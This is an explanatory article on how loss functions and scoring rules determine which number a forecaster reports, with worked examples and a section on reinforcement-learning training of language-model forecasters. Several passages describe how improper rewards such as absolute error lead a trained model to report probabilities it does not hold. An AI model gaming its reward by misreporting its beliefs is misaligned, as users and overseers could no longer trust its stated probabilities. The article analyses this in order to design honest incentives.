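# How the training loss decides which quantity a forecasting model reports

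## What a forecaster can report, and how reinforcement learning trains it

Forecasting means stating, before anyone knows an outcome, what it will be or how likely each possibility is. The forecaster can be a person, a statistical formula or a language model, which is a neural network that generates text piece by piece. Most outcomes worth forecasting are uncertain, so a complete forecast is a probability distribution, which gives a probability for each possible outcome. Many forecasts give a single value instead, such as the temperature a newspaper prints for tomorrow or the delivery date a shop wants. There are several ways to reduce a distribution to one number, and they can give very different answers. People who train a forecasting model score its answers against what happened, and the scoring formula they choose determines which of those numbers scores best.

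### One delayed product, four different numbers

Suppose a company has delayed a product, and a forecaster holds the following view of when it will ship.

| Months from now | Probability | Probability of shipping by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 30% | 70% |
| 6 | 20% | 90% |
| 30 | 10% | 100% |

The middle column is the forecaster's predictive distribution. Its mode, the single most likely value, is 2 months. Its median is 4 months, the first value at which the running total in the last column reaches one half. Other quantiles use different fractions. The 0.8 quantile is the first value at which the running total reaches 80%, which here is 6 months. Someone who must promise a date and meet it at least 80% of the time would want that number.

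The mean weights each value by its probability:

$$0.4 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 30 = 6.2 \text{ months}$$

The mean, 6.2 months, is not one of the four possible waits, and the product ships sooner than that in nine cases out of ten. The unlikely disaster contributes 3 of the 6.2 months. If the disaster meant a wait of 60 months instead of 30, the mean would rise to 9.2, but the mode, the median and the 0.8 quantile would not change.

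Yes/no questions are simpler. "Will the product ship within three months?" has two outcomes, which forecasters usually code as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The probability of yes is 40%, and that number determines the entire distribution. It is also the mean, since $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.4$. A forecaster who reports the mean of a yes/no question therefore reports the full distribution, whereas 6.2 months conveys little about the distribution in the table above.

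A request for a "best prediction" leaves unclear which quantity the forecaster should report. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who note that users sometimes presume forecasters report means, though nobody asked for means, and that some forecasters may report medians, modes or quantiles instead. According to Gneiting, the person asking can resolve this by either naming the quantity or disclosing the scoring formula in advance, so that the forecaster can work out the best answer under that formula. Training a language model is roughly like the second option, except that the model receives the scores but never the formula.

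### Belief, report and loss

The forecaster's belief is the predictive distribution, and the report is whatever the forecaster states, which can differ from the belief. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Murphy (1993) distinguishes consistency, the match between judgment and forecast, from quality, the match between forecast and observation. A forecaster who holds the view in the table but announces "30 months" to keep expectations low is inconsistent, even if the product then takes 30 months and the announcement proves accurate.

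A loss is a number computed from the report and the outcome, and smaller is better. A reward is a loss with the sign reversed. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write $Q$ for the forecaster's best judgment, $P$ for the forecast quoted, and $S(P, x)$ for the reward when the outcome $x$ arrives. The formula for the reward includes neither $Q$ nor any "true" distribution, which nobody observes.

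A loss favours one report over another through its average over many outcomes. Suppose the loss is 0 if the report matches the outcome exactly and 1 if it doesn't. If the product takes 30 months, a report of 30 gets a loss of 0 and a report of 2 gets a loss of 1, even though 2 was the better-founded report. But among a hundred products in the same situation, about forty ship at 2 months, so a forecaster who always reports 2 has an average loss of about 0.6. Always reporting 4, 6 or 30 gives an average of about 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, and always reporting 6.2 gives 1, because it never matches the outcome.

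Those long-run averages are expected losses. For a report $r$ and a predictive distribution $F$, the expected loss is the loss for each possible outcome, weighted by the probability that $F$ gives it, and the best report is the one that makes this sum smallest:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim F}[L(r, Y)]$$

The scorer doesn't need to know the 40%, because each outcome affects the average loss in proportion to how often it occurs. The best report is the mode under the hit-or-miss loss, and the median, the mean or a quantile under other losses.

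### From a resolved question to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a program computes a reward, and an update to the model's weights makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The program can check a mathematical answer immediately, but it can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. Researchers therefore mostly train on questions that have already resolved and withhold the outcomes from the model.

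*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models. The predictor, which is being trained, gets only text dated up to a cutoff. The resolver, whose weights never change, reads later news and records whether the event happened, without seeing any forecast. A typical question, from the follow-up paper *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), is whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The predictor could read articles published up to January 15, and later articles determined the answer.

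The model writes out some reasoning and finishes with a probability. Because a language model draws each piece of text at random from a distribution over possible next pieces, a second attempt at the same question may end in a different probability. Each attempt is a rollout. *Future-as-Label* used four rollouts per question and the follow-up used eight. Each rollout receives one reward when the program compares its final number with the outcome, and the training code then subtracts the average reward of the group. The difference is the rollout's advantage: positive if it did better than its siblings, negative if it did worse. This within-group comparison is the core of an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. (The original version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, a step that can distort forecasts and that both of these studies left out.)

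In the shipping example, four rollouts on "Will the product ship within three months?" report probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The reward is the negative Brier score, $-(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the reported probability and $y$ is 1 if the product ships in time and 0 if it doesn't.

| Report | Advantage if it ships in time | Advantage if it does not | Average, when 40% ship in time |
|---|---|---|---|
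| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.02 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.10 |

If the product ships at 2 months, this question pushes the model hardest toward 80%, the report furthest from what the evidence supported. If it ships later, the push is toward 20%. Only the average in the last column favours 40%. A real question resolves only once, so the averaging has to happen across thousands of different questions, all of which adjust the same weights. Repeating the same questions is no substitute for having more of them. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 resolved contracts from the prediction market Polymarket. They showed it each contract in date order and only once, because further passes led it to learn the outcomes themselves.

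The update itself is a policy gradient. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model seen as a rule for producing answers.) Leaving out some stabilising terms, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give the direction in which the weights $\theta$ move as proportional to

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(o_i)$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts, $o_i$ is the text of rollout $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and the gradient term is the change in weights that most increases the log-probability of that text. The reward affects the update only through $A_i$, which multiplies the gradient term. In ordinary supervised training, a network outputs a number, and calculus gives the direction in which the number should move. Here, when a rollout ends in 60%, the update doesn't show that 45% would have been better. Training can only shift probability among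 the answers the model samples. It also acts on the whole text, so it reinforces bad reasoning along with the final number if that number happens to score well.

### What the model may read

All of this depends on the model not already knowing the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, where the evidence contains information from after the forecast date, from parametric leakage, where the model learned the outcome during its original training. Choosing events that happen after that training prevents parametric leakage. Feature leakage is harder to prevent because web pages get revised and search engines misdate them.

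Keeping the answer out of a model's evidence is even harder when the model gathers that evidence itself. The 2025 Polymarket study gave its model a fixed set of headlines. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search the web during each rollout, with a list of blocked sites, a date filter and a second language model that checked each result for information that reveals the outcome. In one rollout, the question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. The model searched, found that the filter blocked pages it tried to open, and submitted a probability of 20%. No meeting took place, so the Brier score was $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

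*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a forecaster that searches can fail. Suppose everything published by the cutoff supports a 10% chance of shipping within three months, because a supplier has announced a shortage. The model misses that article. What it did read supports 40%, and it reports 60%. The distance from 10% to 40% is an information gap, and the distance from 40% to 60% is a reporting gap. Ye and colleagues prove that if each gap is measured by the expected score lost to it, the two gaps, averaged over questions, add up to the model's whole shortfall against an ideal forecaster. The 40% stands in for the model's "belief". It is what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the retrieved evidence, so we can define it without looking inside the model. Nobody can observe the 40% or the 10%, and training uses only the 60% and the outcome.

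### Distributions a model states and distributions it samples

You can get a whole distribution over shipping dates from a language model in two ways. You can ask for the distribution, so that a single answer lists the four dates with their percentages, or you can ask for a single date a thousand times and count the answers. The two results may not agree.

The distribution a language model describes is often very different from the one its answers follow. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When asked in one call to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls. Much of this gap seems to come from the later training that turns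 a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the OLMo-2 family, whose intermediate versions are public, the distance between requested and sampled distributions grew at every stage of that training. Arabi and colleagues found a small model that put a probability of 0.678 on heads for a coin whose stated chance of heads was 0.005. These models are well behind today's best, which may have a smaller gap.

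*BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting human behaviour, found that stated distributions were generally more accurate than sampled ones. But Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones.

The difference matters for training because a reward normally scores each rollout separately, while a distribution, as Arabi and colleagues point out, is a property of many draws. Suppose each rollout gives one shipping date and receives the hit-or-miss reward. An answer of 2 months always has the highest expected reward, so training moves all the rollouts toward 2, and the 40/30/20/10 spread disappears from the samples even if the model could still state it. Giving every rollout the same score for the group as a whole does not help, because subtracting the group average then makes every advantage zero. Stating the distribution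 within one answer avoids the problem, since a single reward can score all of it.

### Why training may miss the best report

The best report is the one with the highest expected reward, but whether a model learns to give it depends on the number of questions, the answers it happens to sample and the details of the update. The 2025 Polymarket study rewarded models with the Brier score, under which an honest probability is the best report, yet one of them still gave a probability of exactly zero to events that were merely unlikely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues trained the same model with five rewards that share the same best report and got five measurably different forecasters.

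The results of Afifi and colleagues show how much room for improvement can remain. Their trained model averaged a Brier score of 0.254 on 265 new questions, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and the other commercial models they tested. Answering 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25. The market's own prices scored 0.189, so it was possible to predict the outcomes much better than chance, and much of the gap between the model and the market may be due to information the model never found. But a forecaster that recognized how weak its evidence was could have answered 50% every time and scored slightly better than the model. That margin is tiny for 265 questions, though it suggests that some of the remaining error came from how the model turned its evidence into probabilities.

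## Squared, absolute and quantile error: which single number each one rewards

For most common losses, you can find the best report by checking how the expected loss changes when the report rises a little. A higher report is better if the expected loss falls, and a lower one is better if it rises. For a smooth loss, the best report is where the slope of the expected loss is zero, which economists call the first-order condition.

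### Squared error and the mean

Squared error is $(r - Y)^2$, where $r$ is the report and $Y$ is the outcome. The slope of its expected value is

$$\frac{d}{dr}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r-Y)^2\right] = 2\,\big(r - \mathbb{E}[Y]\big)$$

and this is zero only when $r$ equals the mean. For the delayed product the mean is 6.2 months, and the expected squared error there is 65.16. Any other report adds the square of its distance from the mean, so a report of 4 months gives $65.16 + 2.2^2 = 70.0$.

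In 1805 Legendre introduced least squares, the method of fitting a formula by minimising squared errors. Squared error is still the usual choice in research. Gneiting counted 58 papers that used it among the 63 forecasting papers that *Monthly Weather Review* published in 2008.

The statistician Savage showed in 1971 that squared error belongs to a family of losses for which the mean is the best report. Another member, which some economists recommend for judging forecasts of market volatility, is $Y/r - \log(Y/r) - 1$. The slope of its expected value is $(r - \mathbb{E}[Y])/r^2$, which is zero when $r = \mathbb{E}[Y]$, so the best report for the delayed product is again 6.2 months.

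### Absolute error and the median

Absolute error is $|r - Y|$. Raising the report by one day adds a day to the error for every outcome below the report and removes a day for every outcome above it. The slope of the expected loss is therefore the probability below minus the probability above:

$$\frac{d}{dr}\,\mathbb{E}\,|r-Y| = P(Y<r) - P(Y>r)$$

Suppose the forecaster starts with a report of 2 months and raises it. Between 2 and 4 months, 40% of the probability lies below the report and 60% above, so each extra month lowers the expected absolute error by 0.2 months. Between 4 and 6 months, 70% lies below and 30% above, so each extra month raises the error by 0.4 months. The best report is therefore the median, 4 months, with an expected absolute error of 3.8 months. Reporting the mean would give 4.76 months.

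Minimising absolute error is an older method than least squares. Koenker (2016), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, traces it to the eighteenth century, when Boscovich fitted a line by requiring the errors to average zero and then minimising the sum of their absolute values. Edgeworth dropped the zero-average requirement in 1888. The method was then little used until the 1950s, when researchers recognised the calculation as a linear program, which they could solve efficiently.

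### Quantile loss

Absolute error treats a month too early and a month too late as equally bad. Quantile loss gives them different weights, which depend on a chosen level $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_\tau(r,Y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(Y-r) & \text{if } Y \ge r \\ (1-\tau)\,(r-Y) & \text{if } Y < r \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.8$, each month by which the report is too low costs 0.8 and each month by which it is too high costs 0.2. Write $F(r)$ for the probability that the outcome is at or below $r$. A small increase in the report costs $1-\tau$ on the outcomes below it and saves $\tau$ on those above, so the slope is

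$$(1-\tau)\,F(r) - \tau\,\big(1-F(r)\big) = F(r) - \tau$$

As the report $r$ increases, the expected loss falls while $F(r) < \tau$, so the best report is the $\tau$-quantile. In the example, $F$ is 0.7 between 4 and 6 months and 0.9 just after 6. The expected loss at level 0.8 therefore falls until 6 months, where it is 2.36, and then rises. At level 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, so the best report is the median.

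If you have many past outcomes from the same situation, you can find their 0.8 quantile without a loss function by sorting them and counting 80% of the way up. As Koenker points out, sorting stops working once the outcome depends on other variables that differ from case to case, but solving a minimisation problem still works. Bassett and Koenker used this in *Regression Quantiles* (1978) to extend quantiles to regression, so that a line could track the 0.8 quantile of an outcome as the other variables changed. If you fit such a line with two coefficients to 100 data points, normally between 78 and 80 of them fall strictly below it. Forecasting questions are an extreme case of the same problem, because each one has its own evidence and resolves only once.

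Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, applied unequal weights to squared errors instead. Their estimators resemble regression quantiles and are much simpler to calculate. Statisticians call the best report under this loss an expectile. In the notation of Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, the expectile at level $\alpha$ is the value $t$ that satisfies

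$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t-Y)^+\big] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-t)^+\big]$$

where the superscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. At $\alpha = 1/2$ the weights are equal and $t$ is the mean. At $\alpha = 0.8$ the delayed product has an expectile of 11.7 months, almost twice its 0.8 quantile. The quantile depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it, while the expectile also depends on how far away the outcomes are. If the disaster meant 60 months instead of 30, the expectile would rise to 20.9.

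Expectiles are harder to explain to a user than quantiles, because they have no plain reading like "an 80% chance of shipping by then". They do have some natural uses. For example, Ehm and colleagues show that they are the right threshold for deciding whether to invest at a fixed cost when the tax system treats profits and losses differently.

### Exact match and percentage error

An exact-match reward is the hit-or-miss loss turned into a reward. The expected reward is the probability of the value reported, so the best report is again the mode, 2 months. The slope doesn't help derive this, because a small change in the report usually changes nothing.

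For quantities such as temperatures, an exact hit has essentially no chance, so a practical version of the rule has to count near misses as hits. According to Gneiting, the best report under such a rule is the midpoint of the interval that captures the most probability, among intervals of the width set by the tolerance. Changing the tolerance can change the best report. If a report within one month counts as a hit, the best report is 3 months, which covers both 2 and 4 and has a 70% chance of success, although the product never ships at 3 months. With a tolerance of two months, the best report is 4 months, which has a 90% chance.

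Percentage error, $|r-Y|/Y$, is absolute error weighted by $1/Y$, so small outcomes count for more. The best report is the median of the distribution you get by dividing each probability by its outcome and rescaling the results to total 100%.

| Months | Belief | Belief divided by months | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.200 | 64% |
| 4 | 30% | 0.075 | 24% |
| 6 | 20% | 0.033 | 11% |
| 30 | 10% | 0.003 | 1% |

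The distorted median is 2 months. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) calls this quantity the (−1)-median and notes that people who use percentage error typically report something else, because they rarely work out a full distribution. The answer is low because a report between zero and the outcome can't be off by more than 100%, while a report above the outcome can. A report of 6 months when the product ships at 2 months is an error of 200%, but a report of 2 months when it ships at 30 months is an error of 93%.

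Squaring the percentage error leaves the bias in place, since the best report is then 2.5 months. Dividing the error by the report instead of the outcome reverses the bias by giving large outcomes more weight, and the best report becomes 6 months.

The expected losses for four possible reports are below, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Report (months) | Squared error | Absolute error | Quantile loss at 0.8 | Percentage error | Exact-match loss |
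|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.80 | 4.20 | 3.36 | **38%** | **0.6** |
| 4 | 70.00 | **3.80** | 2.56 | 55% | 0.7 |
| 6 | 65.20 | 4.60 | **2.36** | 103% | 0.8 |
| 6.2 | **65.16** | 4.76 | 2.38 | 109% | 1.0 |

The same belief has four different best answers, each correct for its own loss. It is a mistake, however, to ask for one quantity and score another. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. The first knew the process that generated the data and reported the true mean for each day. The second always answered 0.05, and the third always answered 5.

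Under squared error the informed forecaster won, with an average loss of 5.07 against 7.61 for the constant forecast of 0.05. The constant won under absolute error, by 0.96 to 0.97, and under percentage error, where the informed forecaster's loss was about 18 times as large. The informed forecaster lost on these two measures because it reported the mean, which neither of them rewards. When Gneiting had the same forecaster report the median, which in this simulation is 0.455 times the mean, its absolute error fell to 0.86, the lowest of all the forecasts.

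Gneiting collected three surveys of businesses and organisations, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage error and at most 10% used squared error. A business that picks its forecasting method by percentage error will tend to pick one that forecasts too low.

### Rare extremes

Under squared error, outcomes farther from the best report have more influence on it, while under absolute error and quantile loss it only matters whether an outcome is above or below it.

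The choice of loss also affects what a forecaster learns from limited data. Suppose it learns from 20 products in the same situation as the delayed one. There is a 12% chance that none of them has the 30-month wait. In that case the average wait would be about 3.6 months, and a forecaster trained on squared error would learn a number far below 6.2. If four of the 20 have the 30-month wait, the average will usually be well above 6.2. The median is also uncertain with so few cases, but it is the same whether the worst waits were 30 months or 300.

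That stability is useful when extreme values are likely to be recording errors, but it's a defect when the user cares about the extremes. An insurer that pays for each month of delay would lose money if it set its price at the median, since almost half of the expected cost comes from the one product in ten that takes 30 months.

### Which number a user needs

The mean is the right quantity to forecast when forecasts will be added together, because the mean of a total is always the sum of the means. Medians and other quantiles generally lack this property. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example of two products whose sales are independent and follow the same skewed distribution. The best forecast for each product is 2 under squared error, 1.678 under absolute error and 0.693 under percentage error. For the two products together, the best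 forecasts are 4, 3.672 and 2.674. Only the squared-error forecasts add up to the best forecast for the total. Under percentage error, the best forecast for the total is almost twice the sum of the individual forecasts. A company that sets its total budget by adding up forecasts optimized for percentage error will therefore budget far too little, even if each forecast is optimal by that measure.

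The median suits someone who wants a value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and the mode suits someone who benefits only when the forecast is exactly right. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* calls the exact-match loss "typically not substantively relevant", which seems right for sales or waiting times, where a close forecast is usually still useful.

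Quantiles matter when being too high and being too low have different costs. The standard example is the newsvendor, who must decide how many copies to stock before knowing how many customers will come. Suppose each copy costs \$5 and sells for \$7, and unsold copies are worthless. Stocking one copy too few loses \$2 of profit, and stocking one too many loses \$5. If demand is $D$ and the stock is $q$, the loss in dollars is

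$$2\,(D-q)^+ + 5\,(q-D)^+$$

This is 7 times the quantile loss at level $2/7$, or about 0.29, so the best stock is the 0.29 quantile of demand. If demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the newsvendor should stock about 39 copies. The expected demand of 50 would be too many, because an unsold copy loses more money than a missed sale. If each copy cost \$2 instead of \$5, the level would be $5/7$ and the best stock would be about 61.

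In general, the right quantile level is the cost of forecasting one unit too low, divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of forecasting one unit too high. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows that quantiles are the best forecasts under a wide class of economically relevant losses, at a level that depends on the cost of missing in each direction. For the delayed product, the 0.8 quantile is the right date to promise if each month of lateness costs the company four times as much as each month of unnecessary caution.

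A forecaster can learn the stock level without estimating the full distribution of demand. *Applying Deep Learning to the Newsvendor Problem* (2016) describes an earlier method that sorts past demand and picks the observation at the target quantile. With 100 past days and a target quantile of 2/7, that's the 29th smallest observation. The paper replaces the sorting with a neural network trained on the newsvendor's cost, so the stock level can depend on other information about the day.

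When the shop sells out, it records its sales but not the customers it turned away, so it doesn't know the true demand. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a modified loss that doesn't require the true demand has the same best answer as quantile loss on the true demand. The modified loss is designed to reward the quantity the user needs.

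### Yes/no questions

The median can be uninformative when one value is very common. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) gives the example of retail products that sell nothing on most days. The median of such a product's daily sales is zero, while the mean is typically higher. Absolute error would then reward a forecast of zero for every day, which is useless to a shop deciding whether to keep the product in stock.

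Squared error and absolute error often reward similar answers on numeric questions, but they reward very different ones on yes/no questions, where the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1. Squared error rewards reporting the mean, which is the probability of yes, while absolute error rewards reporting the median, which is 1 if yes is more likely than no and 0 if it's less likely. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance therefore minimises expected squared error by reporting 0.7, and expected absolute error by reporting 1.

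| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Squared error, which for yes/no questions is the Brier score, is lowest for the honest report. Absolute error is lowest for a claim of certainty that the forecaster doesn't believe. For a belief $p$ and a report $r$, the expected absolute error is

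$$p\,(1-r) + (1-p)\,r = p + (1-2p)\,r$$

Expected absolute error is a straight line in the reported probability $r$, so its lowest point is at one end. When the believed probability $p$ is above one half, the line slopes downward and the best report is 1, whether the belief is 51% or 99%. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) makes the same argument. With squared error, the slope is $2(r-p)$, so the minimum is at $r = p$ for every belief.

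Under absolute error, a forecaster can gain from exaggerating even without going all the way to certainty. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider someone who believes 60% and announces 65%. The expected squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.2425, but the expected absolute error falls from 0.48 to 0.47. Reinforcement learning with absolute error would therefore reinforce small exaggerations too. Among the four rollouts on the shipping question, the honest report of 40% did best under the Brier reward. If the reward is the negative absolute error, the average advantages for reports of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% are +0.06, +0.02, −0.02 and −0.06. The lowest report does best, and reports of 10% or 0% will do better still if the model later samples them.

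Absolute error here rewards naming the likelier side, as an exact-match reward does. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) makes this precise by replacing each reported belief with the report that scores best under it. Absolute error then becomes the misclassification rate, the share of cases in which the forecaster picked the wrong side. That measure is reasonable if the user will only ever act on "more likely than not", but poor for anybody who would prepare differently for a 51% risk than for a 99% risk.

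Unequal weights cause other distortions. Under quantile loss at level 0.8, the best report is 1 whenever the belief is above 20%, which turns the forecast into an alarm with a low threshold. Weighting squared errors four times as heavily when the event happens has a milder effect. The best report for a belief $p$ is then

$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}$$

which turns a 70% belief into a report of about 90%. Someone might choose these weights because missed events are expensive, without realising that they inflate every probability strictly between 0 and 1. At least this distortion is reversible. A user who knows the weights can work back from 90% to 70%, but nobody can recover a belief from a report of 1 under absolute error.

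Researchers can easily overlook the problem with absolute error when they use it only to compare forecasters. If a forecaster honestly reports a well-calibrated probability $p$ on a question, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$ and the expected absolute error is twice that, $2p(1-p)$. Both measures therefore rank honest, calibrated forecasters in the same order. This agreement no longer holds once a forecaster or a training algorithm adjusts its reports to the measure.

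## Scoring a whole distribution, and the original meaning of hedging

Under absolute error, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets a better expected score by reporting 100%, and a forecaster who knows the formula can exploit this. Meteorologists worried about such incentives long before anyone trained a language model. They wanted a score for probabilities that forecasters could not expect to improve by reporting something other than their belief.

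### Playing the system

Weather forecasters were slow to adopt numerical probabilities. In 1905 W. E. Cooke began attaching rough probabilities to forecasts in Western Australia. An American critic, E. B. Garriott, objected that they "would confuse even the patient interpolator", as Border recounts in *Convexity and incentive design*. The US Weather Bureau did not officially issue rain probabilities nationwide until 1965, according to Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*.

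By then the Bureau had long had a way to score them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described forecasters who chose their forecasts to suit the scoring system, by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier remarked that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will score than to work out the weather. Murphy and Epstein took up the word in a 1967 note. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, cite them for the definition that meteorologists now use, that a forecaster hedges whenever the report differs from the belief. Hedging in everyday speech means being noncommittal, but this older technical sense also covers someone who believes 70% and reports 100%.

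Brier's remedy was to add up squared errors over all the categories an event could fall into. If $f_{ij}$ is the probability given to category $j$ on occasion $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j}(f_{ij}-E_{ij})^2$$

On a yes/no question this counts the same error twice, once for yes and once for no, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern Brier score. Brier illustrated it with ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would have done best by saying 30% every time, which would have scored 0.42. Saying 20% every time would have scored 0.44, and saying 50% would have scored 0.50. Brier wrote that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill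 to justify them.

That example shows that the best constant forecast is the observed frequency. It does not quite prove that forecasters always do best by reporting their true beliefs. Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow and credits the first clear proof to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed a logarithmic score in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. The lecture appeared in print the next year, and again in a later collection, as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992).

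### Why honesty is the best report under the log score

A score is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. In the notation of Gneiting and Raftery, where $S(P,Q)$ is the expected reward for quoting $P$ when the belief is $Q$, properness means

$$S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

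and strict properness means that the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$.

For a yes/no question, let $p$ be the belief and $r$ the reported probability of yes. The log score is $\log r$ if the answer turns out to be yes and $\log(1-r)$ if it turns out to be no. Its expected value is $p\log r + (1-p)\log(1-r)$, and the slope of that expression is

$$\frac{p}{r} - \frac{1-p}{1-r} = \frac{p-r}{r(1-r)}$$

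The denominator is positive for any report strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope is positive while $r$ is below $p$ and negative once $r$ is above it. The expected score therefore rises up to the honest report and falls after it. If the forecaster is certain, only one of the two logarithms counts, and the honest report is again the best. This proves that the score is strictly proper. If the forecaster believes there is a 40% chance that the delayed product ships within three months, the expected log score is −0.673 for an honest report, −0.778 for a report of 20% and −0.754 for 60%.

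Jolliffe and Stephenson give a quick test for other smooth scores. Write $\ell_1(r)$ for the loss when the answer is yes and $\ell_0(r)$ for the loss when it is no. The slope of the expected loss can only be zero at $r = p$, for every belief, if

$$\frac{\ell_0'(r)}{\ell_1'(r)} = -\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The Brier and log scores both satisfy this. For absolute error the ratio is always −1, so it fails everywhere except at 50%.

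The same test shows that a proper score can't be equitable, another property that meteorologists wanted. A score is equitable if all forecasters without skill get the same expected score, whichever constant probability they repeat. That would require the ratio to stay the same for all values of $r$, but properness requires it to vary. So Brier's three unskilled forecasters, who said 20%, 30% and 50%, had to get different scores. Jolliffe and Stephenson think properness matters more, which seems right for a training reward.

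### A convex function behind every proper score

There are infinitely many proper scores, and they all have the same structure. John McCarthy stated this general result without proof in a short 1956 paper. Hendrickson and Buehler published a full proof in 1971, the same year Savage published his account of how to elicit probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this work through to Gneiting and Raftery, whose version covers forecasts of almost any kind of outcome.

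In the yes/no case, take any convex function $G$ on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never bends downward, and define the rewards

$$S(r,1) = G(r) + (1-r)\,G'(r), \qquad S(r,0) = G(r) - r\,G'(r)$$

A forecaster with belief $p$ expects $p\,S(r,1) + (1-p)\,S(r,0)$, which simplifies to

$$G(r) + (p-r)\,G'(r)$$

This is the height at $p$ of the tangent to the curve at $r$. A convex curve lies on or above its tangents, so no report can have an expected score above $G(p)$, and the honest report, $r = p$, scores exactly that. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other tangent is strictly below it at $p$, so the score is strictly proper.

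Conversely, every proper score comes from a convex function, namely the expected score of an honest forecaster. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in $p$. Under a proper score, the honest report has the highest expected score at every $p$, so an honest forecaster's expected score follows the upper edge of these lines, which is convex.

The Brier score, written as a reward, comes from $G(r) = -r(1-r)$, and the log score comes from $G(r) = r\log r + (1-r)\log(1-r)$. A reward of 1 whenever the outcome the forecaster rated more likely happens comes from $G(r) = \max(r, 1-r)$. The graph of this function is two straight lines that meet in a V, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 70% maximizes their expected reward by reporting 70%, but would do equally well by reporting 99%.

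The gap between the curve and the tangent is the extra loss a forecaster should expect from reporting $r$ instead of the probability $p$ they believe. For the Brier score, it is $(r-p)^2$. For the log score, it is $p\log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The extra loss from misreporting a probability can be translated into money. Suppose many people can each pay to protect themselves against a storm that would otherwise cost them \$1. Each should pay if the probability of the storm is higher than their price in dollars. If the forecaster believes 40% but reports 60%, the report misleads only the people whose price is between 40 and 60 cents, and each overpays by their price minus 40 cents. If prices are spread evenly from 0 to \$1, the average loss per person is \$0.02, half the extra Brier loss of 0.04. Gneiting and Raftery describe a theorem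 by Schervish (1989) that extends this to proper scores in general, with each score weighting the possible prices differently. The Brier score weights them all equally, while the log score gives a price $q$ the weight $1/(q(1-q))$, so it depends mostly on the losses of people who act on very small or very large probabilities.

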